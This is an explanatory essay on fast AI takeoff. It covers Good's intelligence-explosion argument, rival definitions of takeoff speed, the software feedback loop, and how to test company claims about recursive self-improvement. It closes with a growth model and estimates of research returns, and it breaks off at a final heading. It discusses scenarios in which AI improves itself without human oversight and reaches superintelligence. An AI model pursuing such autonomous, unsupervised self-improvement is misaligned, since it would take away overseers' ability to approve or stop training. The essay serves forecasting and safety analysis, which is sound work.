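# Fast AI takeoff: what the claim says and how its timing is tested

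## What a fast takeoff is

A fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI in months or less, rather than years or decades. Most versions of the idea rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI, which then contributes more to further development. Humans may do nearly all of the work at the start of this process and none by the end, so a claim about recursive self-improvement is vague unless it specifies how much of the work humans still do. If the process compresses years of AI progress into months or less, it is called an intelligence explosion. The term is about sixty years old, and the argument behind it has changed relatively little since then.

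### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The reasoning from there fills only a few lines of the paper. Its steps are easier to judge separately:

1. People will at some point build an ultraintelligent machine.
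2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than any human designer.
3. Since human designers made it, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine can do the same, and so can its successors, until human intelligence is "left far behind".

By definition, the machine would be better at design than people, but it doesn't follow that anyone would bother to build it. Good was responding to B. V. Bowden, who told British television viewers in August 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless because the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that the builders could have an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he gave no calculation for that figure.

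The argument depends mostly on the repetition in the last step. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), reconstructs the argument in three stages: machines reach human level, then pass the most intelligent human, then get as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The last stage needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could be false. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or very intelligent systems may be no better as designers. Returns may also shrink, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If that pattern continued, every generation would improve on the last, but all of them together would add only about 21%.

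Thorstad (2022) claims in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the argument needs scientifically implausible growth assumptions, and that Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, fail to defend them adequately. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to criticism of this kind, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It still defends the milder claim that self-improvement could change what large AI models can do, quickly and in ways that matter for safety. The mathematics of the loop depends on whether returns grow or shrink, which is partly an empirical question.

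Good's steps also leave out how long one round of improvement takes, which a claim about speed needs. Chalmers fills this gap by adding the premise that the machines will run on hardware much faster than brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave an early version of this argument in a 1996 essay. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings is over in four years. Chalmers points out that physics would stop the doublings well short of infinity, and Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. But the argument shows that any estimate of how long a takeoff lasts has to rest on a claim about what sets the pace of research.

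### Timelines and takeoff speeds

A timeline forecasts when a given milestone will arrive, while a takeoff speed describes how fast change happens afterwards. Good's paper also contains a timeline. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against Good's sense of how hard the problem was but is very little evidence about what such a machine would do once it existed.

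A person can expect AI to arrive late and take off fast, or to arrive early and take off slowly. In 2010, Chalmers held a late and fast view. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but he thought it not unreasonable to expect only years between AI that passes the best humans and AI that leaves them far behind. The early and slow view is more common now. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) very soon, but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

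Cotra, a longtime AI forecaster, argues that most of the argument over risk now stems from this second disagreement. If takeoff is slow, a six-month lead in AI is a commercial advantage, but if it is fast, that lead might put the leader centuries ahead in weapons technology.

### Ways to define the speed

The terms slow, moderate and fast takeoff come from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which measures the time from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Usage has since changed. Almost everyone would now call a six-month takeoff fast, but it is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Old and new statements about "fast takeoff" can therefore refer to durations that differ by a factor of a hundred, even if nobody's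 views have changed.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require measuring intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Christiano's reasoning is that very useful AI will come before overwhelmingly powerful AI and will already have sped up the economy by then. The fast case has few historical precedents. AI Impacts looked for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over four times as many, and found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

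A takeoff can be "slow" in this sense and still be very quick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as all of humanity, because total output then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was about a hundredth of human output. AI growth alone nearly doubles the total over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. By Christiano's test this takeoff is slow, even though AI goes from a quarter of all output to three quarters in two years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the total would grow by only about half in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

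A third approach is to measure the time between two AI milestones. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson, who estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He estimated that significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year. Progress in this model is fast but continuous. The blog compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also stresses in its textbook that speed and continuity are separate properties.

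The gap between milestones is the easiest of these measures to apply inside an AI company, but it depends heavily on how the first milestone is defined. Cotra notes that the people with the very shortest timelines tend to mean something less demanding by "AGI". Their definition is met earlier, so the takeoff that follows looks longer than it would under a stricter one.

Cotra's own yardstick, from February 2026, is progress in physical technology. A "year of progress" is the average yearly improvement that scientists and engineers have made in fields such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the past twenty years or so. The yardstick measures how many such years those fields would advance in each calendar year, supposing that in 2028 AI can do all of their intellectual work. On the fast view, the number stays low for some months while AI improves itself, and then centuries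 of progress arrive in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, progress speeds up more gradually, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, with AI modestly speeding up research or merely keeping it from stagnating.

This yardstick is useful because it measures progress outside the AI companies and doesn't depend on what anyone calls AGI. But nobody has an agreed unit for a year of progress in materials science, and in the fast case the measure hardly changes until the software part of the explosion is over.

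The definitions can disagree widely about the same future. In one hypothetical case, a company has AI at the start of 2030 that matches people across the board and does all of its research, and nine months later it has superintelligence. Regulators, supply chains and cautious customers hold back its use. World output grows by 3% a year until 2032, then by 20% a year for four years, and only later doubles within a single year. This takeoff is fast if measured by the gap between milestones and moderate on Bostrom's scale. It is slow by Christiano's test, because growth of 20% a year doubles output in just under four years, before the first doubling within a single year. On Cotra's yardstick, the answer depends on how soon laboratories and factories can use what the AI designs. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on Davidson's approach, describes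 the underlying distinction as one between capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves, and impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly its effect on the world grows.

### The software loop and the hardware loops

The fast view relies on a feedback loop that needs no new hardware. AI systems propose changes to the algorithms, data or code used in training, write experiments to test them, run the experiments on chips the company already owns, and keep the changes that work. The next system is then more capable for the same computing power, and it does the next round of research. Each round raises effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. An intelligence explosion that runs on this loop alone is called a software-driven intelligence explosion.

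The other loops run through the physical world. Better AI can speed up chip design and manufacture, which makes compute cheaper and better AI possible. It can also earn money that investors put into more chips. These loops are slower because people or robots have to build factories and power supplies. According to Cotra, believers in a slow takeoff also expect AI to improve AI at an accelerating rate, but they think the loop will not be complete until automation covers the whole physical chain that AI depends on.

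How much a feedback loop speeds up a project depends on the share of the project's work that passes through it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, uses Google as an example. If Google's search engine became 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come about 0.05% sooner. A 10% improvement makes a project close to 10% more productive only when the project's own products supply most of what goes into its work. Bostrom calls that point the crossover.

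### The milestones

The most widely used set of milestones for the software loop comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading project's entire coding staff. In 2026 the group reworded this as the point when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new wording is easier to test, since one can at least imagine asking the company which it would give up.

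Coding is only part of research. Researchers must also decide which experiments to run with the available computing power and what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the best human researcher in this skill and can do all of AI research and development. A company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional. That is a far lower bar than Chalmers's comparison of human and mouse, so a takeoff that is complete by the group's definition may be far from complete by his.

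In simulations with the group's model, the gap between SAR and superintelligence can be as short as a few months, or the explosion can fizzle and have to wait for more compute. The outcome depends on whether the AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. The model leaves out the hardware loops. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the results by judgement to account for that and other omissions. This raised the estimated chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years from 43% to 60%, and the chance that it would follow in under one year from 26% to 30%. The group itself warns that its translation from research skill to general ability is very rough.

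### One project or the whole world

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated fast takeoff, under the name "foom", in 2008 on a blog they then shared. They disagreed about whether a single project could take off alone, as well as about speed. Hanson accepted that machines would eventually beat people at pretty much every mental task and might greatly raise economic growth. He rejected a local explosion, in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes within weeks from losing to a single person to overpowering everyone. He rejected it again in his review of Bostrom's book, published on Overcoming Bias.

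Hanson's reason is that intelligence is a name for having thousands of good mental tools, and there is no single place to improve them all. The rest of the world is also improving and selling its tools, so a feedback loop that works inside the project should work nearly as well outside it. Hanson also never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference in nine years of AI research, but that experience ended in the mid-1990s and predates the methods behind current systems, so I would not rely on it.

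In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky gave a measured version of his side of the case, saying that in scenarios more plausible than not, AI systems could gain capability very rapidly, or develop large absolute differences in capability, or both. These possibilities are distinct because a rise can be quick and broad, with several companies and much of the economy advancing together. Hanson's objection does not apply to that kind of rise. Yudkowsky (2021) also disputed how Christiano contrasts fast and slow takeoff. In Christiano's picture, AI changes the world earlier under slow takeoff, but only relative to the date when superintelligence comes within reach. Yudkowsky replied that this date is not the same on both views.

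*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the dated scenario that people most often test against events. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In the scenario, a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence arrive within months of one another in 2027, because each stage of automated research shortens the next. When they published it, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

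## Turning a loose statement, such as a product announcement, into a testable claim

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, names its milestones and dates them, so readers can check it against events. Most public talk of takeoff includes neither milestones nor dates. Executives, investors and journalists use "takeoff", "singularity" and "self-improving" to describe new products, funding rounds and busy weeks on social media. The same words may refer to faster software releases or to the end of human research, so readers have to find out what a statement claims before they can ask whether it is true.

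### What the announcements claim

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." As support, Altman reports hearing from scientists that AI has made them two or three times as productive, and he expects today's tools to help build better AI. He concedes that this is not an AI system updating its own code with full autonomy, and calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had declared humanity past the event horizon "at which AI begins to improve itself". Altman's essay does not define the event horizon that way, and the progress it describes involves people using AI tools.

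A year later, much the same thing happened to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) spread suddenly on social media after Anthropic reported that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent. But in that June 2026 report, quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), Anthropic reserves the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet".

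In September 2026 OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, called it "RSI day at OpenAI" and guessed that RSI was "their new AGI". OpenAI defines the intern more modestly, as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

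GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* announces that the venture fund co-led a $650 million investment in a start-up of that name. It argues that AI is code, that AI can now write code, and that once these two facts connect "the self-improvement loop can be closed". This shows that an AI can edit the program that trains it, but not that the edited program produces a better model. To find that out, someone has to pay for a training run and test the result.

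### Six things such a statement can mean

A loose statement about takeoff may refer to rapid growth in users, more frequent releases, a jump on a benchmark, AI writing a company's code, AI directing research, or AI improving itself without people. Companies often have good evidence for one of the first four, but none of those implies that AI is improving itself without people.

User growth is the measure furthest from the claim of fast takeoff. Altman writes that ChatGPT is in some sense already more powerful than any human who has ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people rely on it. But a company could stop all its research and still gain users for its existing model. More users do bring in money for chips, which feeds a loop, but the loop is slow because it depends on construction.

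More frequent releases are a little closer. The pseudonymous blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, takes them as a sign that a crude form of the loop is already running, because AI agents now speed up many steps of training. But the blogger also says the biggest cause may be a $10 billion industry that hires human experts to design simulated workplaces where models practise. A company can also triple its release rate without progressing any faster, by shipping three small upgrades instead of one large one.

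A jump on a benchmark may also come from more chips, more researchers, or training on problems that resemble the test. Even if AI research assistants produced the whole gain, one jump shows only that one round of the loop worked. For a takeoff, the next round must also produce a gain, and in less time.

The share of code that AI writes is the figure people most often mistake for self-improvement. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI cuts that to zero. The project then takes 60% as long, so it runs about 1.7 times as fast, and automating coding can't speed it up any further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic as reporting that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, but completed only 26% of its research and development work with just high-level human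 supervision in August.

That 26% belongs to the fifth meaning, AI directing research, which deserves more attention than the first four. AI plans and carries out much of the work, while people set the goals and check the results. This isn't AI improving itself without people, but it could still bring much of the acceleration, depending on how long each round has to wait for a person. For example, a round that includes a week-long review takes at least a week.

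### The checklist

To turn a loose statement into a claim that events could contradict, fill in six things:

1. The starting and end states. "Takeoff" needs a point of departure that an outsider could recognise, and an end state with a definition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six different things that people count down to when they discuss timelines, among them an AI system with particular capabilities, an impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. "Singularity" is worse. In Cunningham's collection, the economist William Nordhaus uses the word for economic growth above 20% a year, and Hanson for an economy that doubles in somewhere between a week and a month.
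2. The duration, and the earlier period that serves as the baseline. "Twice as fast" could mean twice the pace of 2023 or twice that of last spring.
3. The mechanism. The claim should specify whether the speed comes from better software, more chips or more money, since only some of these form a loop.
4. The degree of human involvement. The useful questions are who chooses the experiments, who judges the results, and who can approve or stop a training run.
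5. The conditions. A forecast may assume steady chip supplies, or that no government or company pauses development. If a pause comes, a forecast that assumed none hasn't failed.
6. The observation that would count against the claim, with a date and someone in a position to make it.

Announcements nearly always lack the last item, and whoever rewrites the statement can cheat when supplying it. A sceptic will be tempted to pick a strong version that is easy to refute, and a believer a weak one that is bound to come true. Writing down both the weakest and the strongest readings that the words allow helps guard against this.

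### "The takeoff has started"

Altman's sentence does badly on the first item. He comes closest to giving a starting point when he says that 2025 brought agents that can do real cognitive work, but he doesn't say that their arrival started the takeoff, or how an outsider would recognise such work. The end state is "digital superintelligence", which humanity is "close to building", and he defines neither expression. He gives no duration for the whole takeoff, but he does date some parts of it. He says that systems that can figure out novel insights were likely in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world may come in 2027. Either could arrive without a feedback loop. He predicts that technological progress will keep accelerating, but not by how much. His figures are hypothetical. He says that progress will be very different if AI allows a decade of research in a year, or in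 a month. Those would be speedups of 10 and 120 times, and he doesn't choose between them.

He describes the mechanism more clearly, as three loops: AI tools that help with AI research, revenue that pays for more data centres, and robots that build more robots. People still take part in the first loop by using the tools.

In the essay, Altman describes technological progress as one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back. Every moment on such a curve looks like the start of the takeoff, so no observation, in June 2025 or at any other time, could count against the claim that the takeoff has started.

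The weakest reading of the sentence is that AI tools were already helping people do AI research, which was true but not new. The strongest is that a transition to superintelligence had begun and would finish within months. That claim has failed, since no superintelligence had appeared by December 2026. A fair version in between might be that from mid-2025 to mid-2027, OpenAI's researchers, still choosing their own experiments, improve their algorithms at least twice as fast as in the previous two years, after allowing for extra staff and chips. A gain of only 10% would show that the claim was wrong. Altman never said anything this specific, so a critic who tests this version should admit that it is a reconstruction.

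### The claim in Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues published a far more careful claim in September 2026. The group includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They define an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses years of advances into months or less, and they ask whether automating AI research could cause one through software alone.

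The stated mechanism is the software loop, in which each better AI adds to the effective research workforce. The term "AI-driven" also excludes a speed-up that comes only from spending more, so anyone testing the claim has to separate AI's contribution from that of money and chips.

The definition specifies how fast progress must be but not how far it must go, so an intelligence explosion could begin and then stop well short of superintelligence. It also covers a wide range of speeds. Two years of progress in eleven months would qualify at only 2.2 times the normal pace, as would three years in three months, at 12 times. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as would earlier have taken two. On the loosest reading, that is nearly an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues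 must have a stricter reading in mind, because two months earlier they judged that productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for one.

A better threshold comes from their own worked example, in which the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. The starting state is that AI does all the research, with no human involvement in it. The conditions are that returns to research effort (r) stay within the range they cite, 1.2 to 1.9, and that progress isn't held back by shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, or slow processes such as training runs.

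Chan and colleagues want companies to report the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of progress, for instance in algorithmic efficiency. If the share reached nearly 100% at a leading company and the pace had barely changed eighteen months later, the worked example would have failed there. Chan and colleagues also accept a test that researchers could run now, given access to company records. It would measure whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion.

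Two parts of the claim still make it hard to refute. One is the word "could", since the absence of an explosion wouldn't prove that one was impossible. The other is the proviso about bottlenecks, which might excuse any failure. Chan and colleagues partly address this by naming the main frictions beforehand, so that after a failure people would at least have particular places to look for the cause.

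### The dispute over "recursive self-improvement"

METR (2026) attributes a lot of confusion to differing definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI). The definitions differ mostly in how much people can still do before the term stops applying. A useful test case is a company where AI agents choose, run and interpret every experiment, but one manager approves each large training run.

This company has no recursive self-improvement in the oldest and narrowest sense of the term, and dismissing the manager would not change that. Lermen points out in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that Yudkowsky in 2008 meant a running AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls this "hard RSI", and uses "easy RSI" for AI researchers replacing human ones and developing other, better AI. The distinction is worth keeping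 because in the hard case the new version keeps the memories and goals of the old one, whereas in the easy case the successor is a different system that may have different goals. As a general definition, though, the narrow sense leaves out nearly everything AI companies are now trying to do, and a fully automated laboratory could make rapid progress without ever meeting it.

A second use of "recursive self-improvement" drops the self-rewriting and requires only that people be out of the loop. billshope1, in *RSI for AI*, applies the term only when a system can think up, build, evaluate and deploy improvements with no human involved, and calls anything less "human-directed acceleration". Anthropic's June definition also works this way. The threshold is clear and would be hard for a company's marketing department to claim early. But in the test case, the term doesn't apply because a manager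 still signs off, even if research there already runs ten times as fast as before. A safety rule that waited for recursive self-improvement in this sense would therefore take effect late.

The widest use of "recursive self-improvement" counts any AI help with building better AI. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from this use in a 2026 mathematical paper. AI already helps with AI research, and he asks under what conditions that feedback loop could explode. One advantage of this approach is that analysis can begin today, because a loop with people in it can still accelerate. Ord argues that much depends on the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop, which can be studied whether or not people take part. The drawback is that "recursive self-improvement has begun" no longer describes anything new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that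 developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, splits the term into a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its own successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies begins to compound. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) proposes a different goal, "co-improvement", in which AI and human researchers work together from first idea to experiment. That term makes the human role explicit, but it would be less useful as a description, because a company could call its work co-improvement while its staff contributed very little.

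The wide use of the term works best, as long as the speaker always says who does what, as in "AI writes the code and people choose the experiments". This makes sentences longer, but it prevents anyone from presenting evidence that AI assists people as evidence that it works alone.

### Who gains from the claim

Companies that announce progress towards self-improvement have a lot of money at stake. On 11 November 2026 Willison quoted a statement in which Anthropic called its "compute multipliers", techniques that get more out of the same chips, a competitive advantage. Anthropic also predicted in the statement that Claude would eventually discover them "entirely by itself". The company was due to sell shares to the public about a week later, at a valuation that *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) puts at $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio also objects that Anthropic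 commissioned the METR report on its acceleration and then redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic said the details might help competitors.

The claims may still be true, but encouraging charts published before a share sale are weak evidence for them, because a company would publish such charts whether it was close to a takeoff or only wanted to look close. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more informative, such as Anthropic's "We are not there yet" or Altman's "larval". Figures that outsiders have been able to check are also more informative, although the most important records are internal to the companies.

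Waiting for outside confirmation can also mean reacting too late. Mowshowitz complains that many people revised their timelines only after METR's staff had looked inside Anthropic, when the company's own statements should have led them to do so months earlier. If years of progress do begin to happen in months, a delay that long could last through most of the takeoff.

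## Working out what the feedback loop predicts

Chan and colleagues predict that fully automated research could reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. That figure comes from a single equation that takes only a few lines to derive. Whether progress accelerates and how soon it does so depend on different numbers, and researchers know much less about the numbers that determine the timing.

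### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the original equation in 1995 to explain technological growth in a whole economy. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how recent work adapts it to AI. The speed of progress depends on how many researchers are at work and on how much they have already found:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity, and the caret means "to the power of". In the AI version, A is software efficiency, or how much useful work a given amount of computing power can do.

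The exponent λ describes how progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Economists usually put it below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff multiplies progress by only about 1.5.

The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 0.4, then each time efficiency doubles, the percentage growth the same staff can achieve falls by about a quarter. AI research has already used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an idea that people can only have once. Ideas have also become harder to find in computer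 hardware, agriculture and drug development, where a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers.

With a fixed number of researchers, then, percentage growth in Jones's model slows down. Jones explained the steady growth of real economies by pointing out that the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown too. AI changes this part of the model. If AI does all the research, the workforce is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

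L = C · A

Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. This workforce could be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a person's working day of research. That gives a workforce of 20 million, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error, if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's systems.

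Putting the second equation into the first gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, the speed of progress is proportional to A^p, where p = 1+λ−β. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency improves, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

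Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research effort, r. In historical data, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because doubling the research effort then more than doubles the AI workforce, which is more than enough to double the effort again. Ord uses r for the exponent called p here. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ, so a value of r from one paper can't be used directly in the other's equation.

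### A worked example

Suppose that λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Then r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the workforce doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52. Ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.76. Together, these effects make growth about 1.15 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long.

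Swapping the two exponents makes λ 0.4, β 0.6 and r 0.67, so each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. The table gives the length of selected doublings in months and the total time up to the end of each.

| Doubling | Length if r = 1.5 | Total | Length if r = 0.67 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 5th | 2.3 | 15 | 7.0 | 27 |
| 10th | 1.1 | 23 | 13.9 | 81 |
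| 17th | 0.4 | 28 | 36.8 | 257 |

In the first case, growth is ten times faster after about 17 doublings, or 28 months. In the second, the same 17 doublings take more than 21 years, by which time growth is about ten times slower than at the start. It keeps slowing after that but never stops.

The two cases are hard to tell apart early on. After a year, efficiency has doubled about 3.5 times in the first case and 2.7 times in the second, compared with three times at a steady pace. Estimates of software progress are far too imprecise to detect that difference with confidence. Most of the acceleration comes late. When r is 1.5, the first nine doublings take 22 months and the next eight take six.

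A company could automate all of its research and still not get an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, two of them at METR, distinguishes full automation from a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to make progress speed up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

### Estimates of r

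Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Ho and Whitfill published through the research group Epoch AI in November 2025. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward). They measured research effort by counting the papers in each subfield in the OpenAlex database. For results, they used existing estimates of how quickly software efficiency had grown. If research effort doubles and efficiency rises fourfold, r is 2.

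The central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

The intervals don't account for every possible source of error. Counts of language-model papers miss ideas that came from elsewhere, such as residual connections, a design feature of today's models that owes a lot to computer vision. If effort in the wider field grew more slowly than these counts, the true r is higher. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume steady growth. Chan and colleagues raise a problem that could make the measured r too high. Computing power grew very fast during the same years, and some improvements, including the transformer design behind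 current language models, help much more at large scale. Part of the measured r may therefore reflect more chips rather than better ideas, in which case r would be lower in a loop where the number of chips is fixed.

Ho and Whitfill's second method replaces paper counts with the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Their figures give an r of about 0.96. They also warn that if experiments depend on compute as much as OpenAI's spending suggests, all their estimates should be cut to a third of their value when the stock of chips is fixed, which would put them all below 1.

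Estimates by other researchers fall on both sides of the threshold. Tadepalli lists a figure of 0.83 for computer chess, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. I would give this some weight because chess programs have been rated for many years, so their progress is much better measured than that of language models, though chess is a narrower problem. An earlier analysis, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), put r between 1 and 4. Tadepalli gets 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, from the efficiency of running models rather than training them. Running efficiency is closer to what the equation needs because it determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support. It grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold.

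Before any adjustment for compute, r is probably somewhat above 1, but the evidence is weak enough that a single better measurement could change this conclusion.

### What Chan and colleagues conclude

Chan and colleagues did not produce new estimates of r, and their paper drew attention mainly because of who wrote it. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported its release on 28 September. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote the Forethought analysis, are also authors, so the paper isn't independent support for that earlier case.

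The paper concludes that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. It also concludes that preliminary evidence suggests this could set off an intelligence explosion through software alone. It asks governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies, develop ways to slow or steer an explosion, and prepare for one. Olson writes that the authors say self-improving models "will" create an intelligence explosion, but the paper says only that they could. Olson also writes that the authors consider it far from certain.

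For their example, Chan and colleagues average the values for the three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of the current pace of software progress. Growth becomes ten times faster after 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months.

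The loop in Chan and colleagues' example is faster than the one in the table, although its r is lower and its first doubling takes longer. This is because r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how much each doubling of efficiency adds to the pace. The difference is 0.39 in the example and 0.2 in the table, so to reach a tenfold pace, efficiency has to rise about 370-fold in the example and 100,000-fold in the table. Nobody knows whether software efficiency can rise that much on a fixed set of chips.

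The values behind the 17 months are the least certain part of the estimate. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, so each researcher would get more done as others were added. Ho and Whitfill call estimates above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data can't determine λ and β separately, and hope that their ratio, r, is still about right. But calculating a date requires the separate values. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 0.6, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 37 months instead of 17.

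Uncertainty about r itself spreads the dates even further. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) took the interval for r in computer vision, kept β at 1.01 and calculated when the equation would reach infinity. In this illustration, r has a 74% chance of being above 1. When it is, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. An r only slightly above 1 still leads to an explosion in the model, but a very slow one. A forecast that gives only the central date leaves out both the chance of a long wait and the chance that r is not above 1.

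### Growth that never reaches infinity
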